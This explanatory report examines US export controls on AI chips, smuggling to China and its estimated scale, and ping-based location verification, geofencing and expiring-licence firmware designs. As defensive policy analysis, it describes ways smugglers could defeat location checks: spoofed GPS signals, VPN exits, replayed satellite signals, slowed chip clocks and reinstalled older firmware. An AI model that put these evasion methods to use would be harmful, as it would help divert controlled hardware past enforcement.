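# Geofencing AI Chips as an Export Control: Feasibility, Costs and the Limits Set by Cloud Access

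## What do AI chip export controls restrict, and what would geofencing add?

Geofencing an AI chip means making it stop or slow down outside an approved area. It is one proposal for enforcing export controls, which are government rules on which goods may go to which countries and customers. The United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, mainly to keep China from using them to develop AI for military and intelligence work. Smugglers have still taken large numbers of the chips to China, and US officials often cannot tell where a chip is once it has left its first buyer.

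An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor used to train and run AI models. Most of the chips at issue are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia: the A100, its successor, the H100, and the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. They run in servers mounted in racks in data centres. A B200 has more computing power than an H100, so analysts often convert a mixed stock of chips into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

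### What the United States restricts

The controls require exporters to get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. BIS's policy for reviewing applications determines how close this requirement comes to a ban. BIS issued its first broad controls on advanced chips, and on computers containing them, on 7 October 2022, and tightened them a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

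The controls have grown since then "in fits and starts", as the law firm Morrison Foerster put it in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In April 2025 the Commerce Department began to require licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. It lifted that restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports, according to the research group Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, the most powerful AI chip Washington had ever approved for sale there, as McGuire noted in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. A month later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau, but the most advanced chips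 remain off limits.

Export controls can restrict where a chip goes, who receives it, or what the recipient does with it. Lawyers call these destination, end-user and end-use controls, and a shipment that satisfies one can still violate another.

Some export controls depend on a chip's destination, and China is the obvious example. On 19 November 2026 BIS extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reports that BIS believes these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Diversion means moving a chip to a place or customer that its export authorisation does not allow; smuggling is deliberate diversion. Exporters can send chips to American companies in those five countries without this licence if they file certain reports.

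Since November 2023, the end-user control has required exporters to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to certain companies, wherever they operate. It covers any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia falls under the rule even if its chips never leave Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restated this in guidance of 31 May 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the point had become unclear when the government dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that BIS never enforced.

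The November 2026 rule also created an end-use control. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that supplies Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power, typically rented over a network.

### How BIS loses sight of a chip

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but other companies manufacture them abroad, where American police and customs officers have little reach. According to Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), some customers buy from Nvidia directly, some from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo, and some through distributors and resellers. The few major distributors rarely sell to the final customer, and instead supply the many smaller resellers around the world. A chip can therefore change hands four times between Nvidia and the data centre that uses it. Jacob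 Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that each of those transactions is an opportunity for smuggling.

Erich Grunewald, who studies chip policy at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the usual smuggling method to Transformer for *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor imports the chips legally into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them and ships them to China, after which the shell company disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. Chinese sellers have told reporters about labelling the goods as tea or toys, according to Grunewald and Fist (2025) in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

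The biggest alleged scheme followed the same route. US prosecutors accuse people connected with Super Micro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that had no room for them. Brokers then allegedly moved most of the servers to China. On 8 December 2026 the prosecutors added a Chinese national to the case. They say he used his own companies to hide that orders were for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). They also allege that the conspirators set up dummy servers to fool inspectors. Singapore has separately investigated Megaspeed over servers that passed through the city on their way to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere, as Newsday reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

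Diversion is not noticed sooner partly because of the liability rules. Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. BIS guidance requires sellers to inquire when they see red flags and forbids them to "self-blind". But companies face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, and BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties without proof of knowledge. Grunewald and Fist conclude that companies have reason to do only minimal checks, and that chip firms often do not know where their products end up.

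Export filings show BIS the total that exporters have shipped to a customer, but not what is at the customer's site today, and the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. BIS also has few people to send for inspections. In 2025 it had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and Chinese law and a US–China agreement reportedly limit its investigations inside China. The administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal 2027, up from $191 million in 2025, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that would be too little.

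BIS relies on trade and licence data, intelligence, tips, confessions by companies and occasional visits. These methods catch smuggling rings, as the indictments show, but BIS cannot use them to locate a given chip. *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, published by AI Frontiers, quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, as saying that the bureau has "no reliable way" to know where chips go after the first export.

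### How many chips have reached China

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) calls the diversion of AI chips indisputable and its volume unknown, which is about right. In 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". That claim is no longer tenable and may not have been tenable when he made it.

Two estimates of chip smuggling into China circulate. The first, about 140,000 chips in 2024, is Grunewald and Fist's median estimate, with a plausible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They extrapolated from press reports with a probabilistic model, multiplying the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell in a year. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The advertised stock implied around 100,000 H100s, but they call these data patchy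 and probably unreliable.

The second figure is "over 450,000" for 2024 and 2025 together, which Tavenner attributes only to "one estimate." It cannot come from CNAS, whose model stops at 2024. The best match is Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate through 2025 and got 452,000, which looks closer, but that figure is in H100-equivalents and corresponds to about 378,000 actual chips.

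| Chips smuggled to China: median (90% interval) | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |

(The yearly medians do not add up to the two-year median, because the distributions are lopsided.)

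Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways, reasoning that every smuggled chip must first leave the legitimate supply chain and then find a buyer there. The first method added up publicly alleged diversions, discounted them for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. The second multiplied the number of dealers by the sales of each, much as CNAS had, and added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. The first gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. Combining them gave a median of 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

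The agreement between the two methods is weaker support than it looks because they share several cases. The rows in the table are not independent either, since the dealer model takes its main parameters from CNAS. The larger problem is that the share of smuggling that is detected is uncertain. Epoch AI assumes 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, but this is a guess based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The same known cases imply a total eight times larger at 10% than at 80%. The 450,000 figure is the middle of a very wide range, so "hundreds of thousands" is a fair summary of the evidence.

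The cases on record add up to fewer chips, about 157,000 on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. Two entries, Super Micro with about 80,000 and Megaspeed with 50,000, make up more than four-fifths of that total, and both are uncertain as counts of chips that reached China. In the original Super Micro indictment, prosecutors said that most of the servers went to China but specified only $510 million worth as having arrived. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the at least 136,000 GPUs the company imported and the equivalent of some 86,000 that Nvidia found at its sites. The missing GPUs may not have gone to China, so Epoch AI put the true figure anywhere between zero and 50,000. It also treated the two cases as separate, but prosecutors have now tied Megaspeed to the Super Micro scheme, so some servers may be counted in both entries.

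The evidence for smaller cases is stronger. A plea deal supports the figure of 1,776 H100s in a case against a company called Hao Global. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months. It also traced 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and says its findings almost certainly understate the problem. New cases continue to appear. In October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company accused of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*).

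### A server in the wrong city

Suppose BIS licenses a server for a data centre in Malaysia, and a reseller ships it to Shenzhen instead. Three different technologies could then apply, and writers on the subject often treat them as one.

With *location verification*, an outside party checks where the chips are and finds that they are not in Malaysia. The server keeps running, but BIS now knows which machine is missing, and its records may show who exported it and who bought it.

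*Geofencing* makes chips work normally only in an approved area. If the chips were stolen and taken to Shenzhen, they would stop or slow down without anyone having to notice the theft or give an order.

A *kill switch* lets someone other than the owner disable the chips remotely. A server moved from Malaysia to Shenzhen would keep running until someone, for example at Nvidia or in the US government, decided to turn it off. That person could also turn off a server that had never left Malaysia.

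A geofence needs some kind of location check, but a chip can have a location check without a geofence, and a kill switch without either. These mechanisms have been confused in the debate over chip security. When Chinese authorities raised worries about the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025, the company replied that they contained no kill switches and argued that such switches were a bad idea. Yet the Chip Security Act, the US bill that had helped to stir up those worries, called for a means of detecting diversion and did not require a kill switch, as Transformer pointed out. *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, in the trade magazine Semiconductor Engineering, rightly distinguishes showing where a chip is from restricting where it can work. Mistakes do more harm when location is used to restrict chips, because a false reading then shuts down a lawful customer instead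 of wasting an investigator's time.

Geofencing is attractive because, if it worked, it would make a stolen server useless, or at least much less useful, on arrival, without six officers having to find it. At present, an export licence binds people, and the chips keep working for whoever has them even after those people break its terms.

However, it would do so only for controls on destination. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. Its location would be the same in both cases. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia can break the end-user rule with chips that have never moved, and a company in Beijing can rent time on chips that remain in their licensed location. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing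 Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS acknowledged this difficulty by presenting its November 2026 rule as a way to align the treatment of remote access with the controls on physical shipment. The value of geofencing therefore depends on how often a chip's location indicates who benefits from it.

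## How can a chip's location be checked from a distance?

A geofence can only be as good as its location check, and BIS needs the same check even just to find missing chips. CSET's researchers reviewed five ways to locate an exported chip: visiting it, having the owner mail it in, inspecting it over video, relying on inventory software, and geolocation, which uses signals to work out its position. They wanted a method to be verifiable (roughly, an outsider can confirm the result), accurate (precise enough to use), secure (hard to fake) and repeatable over time. According to Tavenner, only physical inspections and one form of geolocation met all four criteria. Every other method failed the security criterion, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy.

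The form of geolocation that passed is ping-based location verification, in which a server at a known place times a signed reply from the chip and works out how far away the chip can be. This may seem an odd winner, because it is by far the least precise kind. Brass and Aarne compared the options for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024):

| Method | Typical precision | Evidence used | Main weakness |
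|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | 3–100 m | Satellite signals that the chip receives and reports | Poor reception indoors, easy to fake |
| Network clues | 50–500 m in most cities | Internet addresses, Wi-Fi routers, cell towers | Easy to misdirect |
| Ping-based | 10–1,000 km | Travel time of a signed reply | Imprecise, needs many trusted servers |

### Satellites and network addresses

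A GPS receiver calculates its position from satellite signals. AI chips sit in metal racks inside buildings full of radio interference, and the signals often cannot get through the walls. An operator could run a cable from the rack to an antenna on the roof, but the receiver would then give the antenna's position rather than the chip's.

GPS is also easy to fake. The civilian signal is unencrypted, and researchers have built a transmitter that imitates it for about $200. A team at the University of Texas at Austin once used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without the ship's instruments detecting anything wrong. BIS would also receive only the chip's report of its position, with no measurement of its own to check it against.

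A smuggler could fake a chip's location even if satellite signals were authenticated. Europe's Galileo system can authenticate its civilian signal, and an unsigned technical proposal, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests using it as a supplement for data centres near sensitive borders. But authentication only establishes which satellite sent the signal. A smuggler could capture the genuine signal at a licensed site in Malaysia and replay it to a chip in Shenzhen, and IAPS warns that even encrypted systems might be vulnerable to such replays.

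Websites guess a visitor's country from network clues, and a chip's location can be estimated the same way. Every internet connection has an IP address, and public records list which network holds which addresses. Phones can be located more precisely from nearby Wi-Fi routers and cell towers, but an AI chip has no antenna for that, so in a data centre the IP address is usually the only clue. The address belongs to the connection, not the chip. If an operator in Shenzhen sends the chip's traffic through a virtual private network (VPN) with an exit in Malaysia, the chip appears to be in Malaysia. IAPS cites a demonstration in which a researcher fooled a network-based method with less than $120 of equipment. Such a check would catch only careless smugglers.

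### Timing a signed reply

In a ping-based check, the verifier does the measuring. The check needs a trusted server at a known place, called a *landmark server*, and a chip capable of *attestation*, which means proving its identity with a secret key stored inside it.

1. The landmark generates a fresh random number, called the challenge, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its attestation key and sends the signature back.
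3. The landmark stops the clock when the signature arrives, and confirms that it came from that chip and matches that challenge.
4. The landmark repeats the exchange, typically about 20 times, and keeps the shortest time.
5. Other landmarks do the same, and a central system combines their results.

The challenge has to be random because a predictable one would let the chip's holder collect signatures in advance and store them on a computer close to the landmark. The signature has to come from a key that exists only in that chip, because anyone who stole the key could have another machine answer instead. The landmark times the reply with its own clock, so tampering with the chip's clock has no effect. The landmark keeps the shortest time because network congestion can only lengthen a reply.

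The distance follows from the speed of light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms), two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Let *t* be the measured round-trip time in milliseconds, *s* the least time in which the chip can sign, and *d* its distance from the landmark in kilometres. The signal has to cover *d* twice in the time that remains after signing, so

2*d* ≤ 200 × (*t* − *s*), and therefore *d* ≤ 100 × (*t* − *s*).

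The chip can thus be at most 100 km away for each millisecond of round-trip travel. Radio and laser links can carry a signal at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, so a verifier worried about them can use 150 km instead.

The value of *s* has to be the fastest possible signing time. If the landmark subtracted the average, a chip that signed faster than average could be farther away than the calculated limit. A verifier who does not know the minimum should subtract nothing and accept a larger circle.

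The method is secure because an operator can delay a reply but cannot get it to the landmark sooner than light could carry it. A chip can therefore seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. This is strictly true only of the 150 km bound, since a private microwave or laser link could beat the 100 km one. Leasing "dark fibre", which is spare cable without other people's traffic on it, would not beat either bound, because light travels no faster in it than in any other glass. Dark fibre does matter for the estimates below that assume ordinary internet delays.

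A quick reply is therefore much stronger evidence of a chip's location than a slow one. A delay of 100 ms might come from a chip in Shenzhen, or from a chip in Kuala Lumpur behind a congested router. The chip's owner has to show that the chip is near a landmark, and BIS cannot use pings to find a chip whose holder is hiding it. IAPS describes the method as a way for owners to make verifiable claims about where their chips are. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise presents it as a cheap way for owners to show that they still have the chips they bought.

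### Singapore, Shenzhen and Hong Kong

Suppose BIS has licensed a server for a data centre in Singapore, and a landmark elsewhere in the city measures a round trip of 8 ms. Signing takes the chip at least 2 ms, which leaves at most 6 ms for travel. The chip is therefore within 600 km of the landmark if the signal travels at the speed of light in fibre, or within 900 km if it travels at the speed of light in a vacuum.

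Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A signal would take 26 ms to get there and back through straight fibre, and more than 17 ms even at the speed of light in a vacuum, not counting time for signing. So the chip is not in Shenzhen, and manipulating the network could not have produced this reading from there. To fake it, the operator would need the key or control of the landmark.

This measurement alone can't rule out Malaysia, because Kuala Lumpur is only about 300 km from Singapore. A second landmark, in Kuala Lumpur, might rule out Singapore. If it measured 3 ms, the chip would be within 100 km of Kuala Lumpur and could not be in Singapore. If it measured 7 ms, the chip would be within 500 km and could be in either city. Each measurement gives a circle around its landmark, and the chip has to be somewhere in the area where all the circles overlap.

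A verifier may need to confirm that a chip is in Hong Kong and not in neighbouring Shenzhen. The two city centres are about 30 km apart, and light in fibre covers that distance there and back in 0.3 ms. The Singapore landmark cannot distinguish between the cities because both are about 2,600 km away from it. A landmark in central Hong Kong could exclude central Shenzhen only if the reply came back within 0.3 ms after subtracting the signing time, or within 0.2 ms on the stricter bound. Routers and the chip's own server can easily add that much delay. An uncertainty of 1 ms in the signing time makes the chip's distance uncertain by 100 km, more than three times the distance between the two city centres.

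Distinguishing between this particular pair doesn't matter for US export controls, because BIS has treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020. But the same problem arises wherever a permitted site is close to a restricted one. IAPS gives the example of Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* says the borders between Taiwan and China and between the two Koreas would need an especially dense set of landmarks.

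### What real networks do to the estimate

The formula assumes straight cables and uncongested routers. In practice, internet traffic follows commercial agreements between networks, and its route can be roundabout. IAPS traced a likely path from Moscow to a website hosted in New York through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, lengthening the journey from 7,500 km to 11,050 km. A round trip between Seoul and Shanghai averages about 356 ms, slightly more than one between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is roughly nine times as far away. Under the formula, 356 ms allows a distance of up to 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so that measurement cannot rule out any location.

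If the verifier sticks to the physical bound, these detours cannot make a smuggled chip pass the check, but they do cause chips at their declared locations to fail. In an IAPS example based on real ping times, a Japanese company says that its chip is in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. Signals between data centres in the two cities take 4.665 ms each way, which puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka and makes a location in China implausible. If the company had secretly resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the signal would take 24.24 ms each way. The chip could then be anywhere within 4,848 km of Osaka, which would give an investigator reason to ask questions.

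The example works only if signals are assumed to travel at the speed of light in fibre. At the vacuum speed, the ping shows only that the Tokyo chip is within 1,400 km of Osaka, which is just far enough to include Shanghai. From its own trials with real ping times, IAPS expects that the vacuum-speed bound would fail to clear legitimate chips in perhaps more than half of cases. That is a serious problem for a geofence, though an investigator could tolerate it. The obvious remedy is to add a landmark in Tokyo.

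The other remedy is calibration, in which landmarks ping each other across known distances to measure how long a signal usually takes in their region. The unsigned proposal takes its method from *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), a location protocol by Peiyao Sheng and colleagues. The method fits a curve that gives a maximum distance for each delay, set so that about 95% of observed cases fall below it. Calibrated circles are much smaller than the physical ones, so they are better for telling neighbouring countries apart.

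However, calibration removes the guarantee. If 5% of the circles are too small and ten landmarks make independent errors, the chance that at least one wrongly excludes the chip's true position is 40%. Real errors are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. Calibration also loses some of the asymmetry, because an operator whose private line, such as dark fibre, is faster than the regional norm will seem nearer than they are. *BFT-PoLoc* deals with part of the problem by having the participants sign their pings and by using a calculation that tolerates some faulty or dishonest landmarks. The unsigned proposal would also repeat the measurements, and flag a chip only after suspicious readings over several hours or days.

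As evidence of accuracy, proponents usually cite a 2022 result from Katharina Kohls and Claudia Diaz, who located nodes in Europe with a median error under 100 km. According to the unsigned proposal, they used 80 landmarks sampled from a network of 3,500 nodes, and Sheng and colleagues reached similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks. IAPS mentions recent algorithms with a median error below 10 km when landmark coverage is excellent.

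CSET is less optimistic about AI chips. It puts the best-case precision at about 20 miles (32 km), too coarse to tell nearby data centres apart, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing Tech Times. Twenty miles is about the distance between the centres of Hong Kong and Shenzhen. Nvidia's own latency-based software should be about as precise as standard internet geolocation services, according to a Reuters report repeated in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*.

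The academic results probably overstate the accuracy that an enforcement agency could expect. The median error does not show the worst few per cent of errors, which matter most to an agency because they would lead it to suspect lawful customers. The experiments covered Europe and the United States, where networks are dense and well connected, but many of the known smuggling routes run through Southeast Asia. Neither experiment involved AI chips, and the time a chip takes to sign a response adds further error.

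The main evidence from actual AI chips is a demonstration on Nvidia H100s, which Avellar and Grunewald call a successful but "rudimentary" prototype. Transformer reports that it used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial cloud service, as landmarks. The demonstration showed that an H100 can take part in a location check using its existing features, and that a verifier can rent landmarks instead of building them. It does not show how well the method would locate 100,000 chips in 30 countries. Still, most decisions BIS would want to make depend on which country a chip is in, and if a data centre is several hundred kilometres from the nearest restricted border, an error of 100 km is too small to place it on the wrong side.

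### How many landmarks?

The number of landmarks needed depends on what the verifier wants to know. IAPS considered only the task of confirming that a chip is *not* in a restricted country. A site counts as covered if a ping there shows that the chip is closer to the landmark than the nearest restricted territory is. North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe are far enough from China and Russia to need only several landmarks each. East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia would need roughly one for each major city or subregion. IAPS concluded that several dozen in total would probably be enough.

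Other estimates are higher. Transformer attributes to IAPS an estimate of 100 to 500 new servers near the world's major data centres, and AI Frontiers writes that earlier research achieved good accuracy worldwide with fewer than 500. These figures are probably higher because identifying the metropolitan area a chip is in takes many more landmarks than establishing that it is outside China. A programme aimed at a few countries with a high risk of diversion could start near the bottom of the range.

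The placement of landmarks matters as much as their number. One landmark 50 km from a chip lets the verifier locate it more precisely than a dozen on other continents. The unsigned proposal recommends placing landmarks in data centres that connect directly to chip owners' internet providers, because a cloud company's private backbone can add delays. Landmarks inside China would improve the estimates for the places nearest to it, but IAPS points out that Chinese agents could gain physical access to them. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate both the landmarks and the servers that collect their reports, to avoid conflicts of interest.

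The verifier also needs a record of where each chip is supposed to be. For example, a chip found within 100 km of Kuala Lumpur is in the wrong place if it was licensed for Jakarta, but the verifier has to look up its serial number to know that. CSET would give the job of keeping this record to a single body, such as BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party, which would stay responsible for the chip however often it changed hands.

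### Signing in software, firmware or hardware

The maker gives each chip its key during manufacture. Designers still have to choose where to put the code that receives the challenge and returns the signature. Writers often call a scheme "pure software" if it requires no new circuits, even if it changes the firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip itself. But a server's owner has much less control over a chip's firmware than over the server's ordinary software.

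In the software version, a program on the server's main processor (CPU) handles the communication and requests a signature from the AI chip. Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, works this way. According to Nvidia, the customer installs a small open-source program on each machine, which collects measurements from the GPU, and the GPU signs them with certificates stored on the device. Customers can start using the program quickly and inspect its code, but they can also remove it.

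The CPU usually has to be involved, because most AI chips cannot run the whole protocol themselves. The anonymous proposal therefore requires that the CPU only relay messages the AI chip has signed, and never be able to copy the key or create signatures. Otherwise a smuggler could send the AI chip to Shenzhen and leave the CPU in Malaysia to answer the pings. If the CPU can only relay messages, the detour to Shenzhen would show up in the timing, provided the AI chip signs during the timed exchange. A design that checks the chip's identity once and then times ordinary pings would be faster and simpler, but it would locate the CPU instead of the AI chip.

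In the firmware approach, the code that answers the challenge runs on the chip. Avellar and Grunewald say the maker would have to supply a unique key for each chip, secure storage for it, a narrow interface through which the rest of the chip can request signatures, and software to communicate with the landmarks. Much of this already exists. Nvidia's GPUs contain security processors that can perform cryptographic operations, and the H100 has a trusted execution environment, a protected area that shields keys and data from the rest of the machine and its operator. According to IAPS, the maker could probably build location checks on either.

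James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a former firmware engineer at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he did not expect the update to be much work for Nvidia. IAPS has estimated that a systematic rollout could take as little as six months, according to Transformer. The approach is weakest for chips that have already left the factory, because someone has to install the update, and a company that holds smuggled H100s in Shenzhen has no reason to do so.

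New hardware would take longer. Major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a quicker option, which is to place a separate secure processor beside the AI chip and enclose both in a tamper-proof case. If someone tried to extract the key or interfere with the location check, the mechanism could destroy the chip. The paper estimates one to two years for development and about another year for mass production and for retrofitting existing chips. Such hardware is meant to protect the key from people with physical access to the chip. A dedicated circuit could also sign faster and with less variation in timing, which would shrink the circle a little, but it would not shorten the detours that signals take between the chip and the landmark.

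Firmware seems the sensible place to start if the goal is only detection. After a mistake or a successful attack, BIS loses a lead but can still send an inspector. Geofencing relies more heavily on the same code, because anyone who defeats it gets a working chip.

### Which chips could take part

The H100 demonstration suggests that Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, can provide the signatures. But Nvidia's service supports attestation only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. Hopper customers can use the service to monitor their chips, but it does not give them cryptographic proof of the chips' identity. Since the H100 can attest, this looks more like a decision about which products to support than a hardware limit. The lack of support matters because H100s are common in the recorded smuggling cases. The older A100 is not on Nvidia's list of supported chips. IAPS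 thinks AMD's GPUs probably also contain a suitable security processor, but is less sure about them.

Even a suitable chip can reply only when it is switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald stress that the method reveals little between export and installation, when chips are in crates, trucks and warehouses, and this is when much of the known diversion happened. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, a ping would have revealed the swap only later, when the servers failed to report from the data centre where they were supposed to be.

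Some lawful chips never connect to the internet either, because military contractors and other cautious customers keep them in "air-gapped" data centres. Ordinary company firewalls also block unexpected pings unless the owner makes an exception. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, points to periodic on-site audits as the alternative for air-gapped sites. The unsigned proposal would require owners to report when they resell a chip or take it out of service, so that the verifier can tell which unresponsive chips have an explanation.

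Chips that stop replying are therefore likely to be the most common warning sign, and BIS would need a rough idea of how many normally do. One starting point is a study cited by Avellar and Grunewald, which covered 1,056 A100s and H100s at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Operators there replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year because of hardware and memory failures. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would lose about 45 a year, so broken hardware would be unlikely to explain 2,000 of them going silent in the same month.

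For silent chips, Avellar and Grunewald also suggest random return requests. BIS would pick serial numbers and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to the nearest US embassy, consulate or trade office, which is too little time to bring them back from another country. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective, whereas CSET found that mail-in inspections fall short on security. Both judgements are defensible. A smuggler could put the right serial number on the wrong chip, as Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge. But inspectors with the chip in hand can switch it on and have it sign a challenge, and a false label would not help it pass that test.

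## How would a chip be made to stop working outside an approved area?

A location check can show that a server has left Malaysia, but it won't stop the server from working in Shenzhen. A geofence also needs a rule about where the chip may run, a component that can halt it, and protection against an owner who tries to remove that component. The rule is easy, but the protection is hard because the owner has physical access to the chip and can spend months on it.

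The designs differ mainly in who applies the rule and in what happens when the chip loses its connection.

| Design | Who decides | If the connection drops | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip works out its own location | The maker, in advance, through the firmware | Depends on the rule the maker chose | Firmware, and a clock the owner cannot alter |
| Expiring operating licence | The licence issuer, at each renewal | The chip runs until its licence runs out, then stops | Firmware on chips such as the H100; new silicon for stronger protection |
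| Disabling by command | Whoever holds the command key | The chip keeps running | Probably only firmware |
| Reduced speed or networking | Whoever controls the trigger | Depends on the trigger | Perhaps firmware for crude limits; new silicon for fine ones |

### Chips that locate themselves

O'Gara and colleagues mention that a chip could determine its own location and restrict itself where export controls apply. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think firmware updates could add this ability to chips. The chip would time signals from several landmarks and shut down or limit its functions if the timings placed it in the wrong country.

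The chip would time the signals with its own clock, whereas in an ordinary ping-based check the landmark does the timing. A signal takes 26 ms to travel from Shenzhen to Singapore and back through straight fibre. If an owner with access to a chip in Shenzhen slowed its clock to a quarter of its normal speed during the check, the chip would measure 6.5 ms and place itself within 650 km of Singapore. So the design needs a clock that the owner can't alter. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a reliable real-time clock among the requirements for a security processor that enforces time-dependent rules. Alternatively, the landmarks could do the timing and send the chip a signed result, which would be similar to a licence.

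*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI development, argues that governments could require new chips to prove their location in order to function. The paper's reason is that a mechanism the owner can turn off cannot rule out that a chip is running somewhere unauthorised.

### Licences that run out

Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed "operating licenses" for AI chips in a paper for CNAS (2024), and Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation described a similar scheme the same month. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) then worked out a version that needs only firmware. A regulator issues each licence as a small file signed with the regulator's private key. The file contains the licence number, the identity of the chip it applies to, and the number of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's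 internal clock) that the chip may run.

1. When the chip starts up, *secure boot* checks the maker's signature on the firmware. Firmware without a valid signature does not load.
2. The firmware looks for a stored licence. It checks the regulator's signature, the chip's ID, and whether the licence number is higher than any the chip has used before.
3. If the licence passes, the chip permanently records its number and adds the allowance to a usage counter. Normal work can begin.
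4. The counter falls with every clock cycle. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence, and without one it does no more computing.

The signature stops owners from writing their own licences, the chip ID stops them from using one licence on thousands of chips, and the rising number stops them from using it twice. The firmware contains the public key for checking the regulator's signature, so an owner who replaced that key would invalidate the maker's signature on the firmware. Consumer devices already use secure boot. Apple's Secure Enclave, which a December 2024 CNAS primer cites as a well-designed example, ensures that iPhones and MacBooks run only legitimate firmware and operating systems.

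Secure boot alone would not stop an owner from reinstalling the firmware that Nvidia shipped before the licensing scheme, because that firmware carries a genuine Nvidia signature. Petrie's design therefore relies on *rollback protection*, in which the chip stores a minimum firmware version number that can only increase and does not load anything older. But the number increases only when someone installs an update, so an owner whose chip runs a flawed release can exploit the flaw indefinitely by not updating. Petrie suggests making updates a condition of keeping the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases, though neither incentive would matter much to a smuggler.

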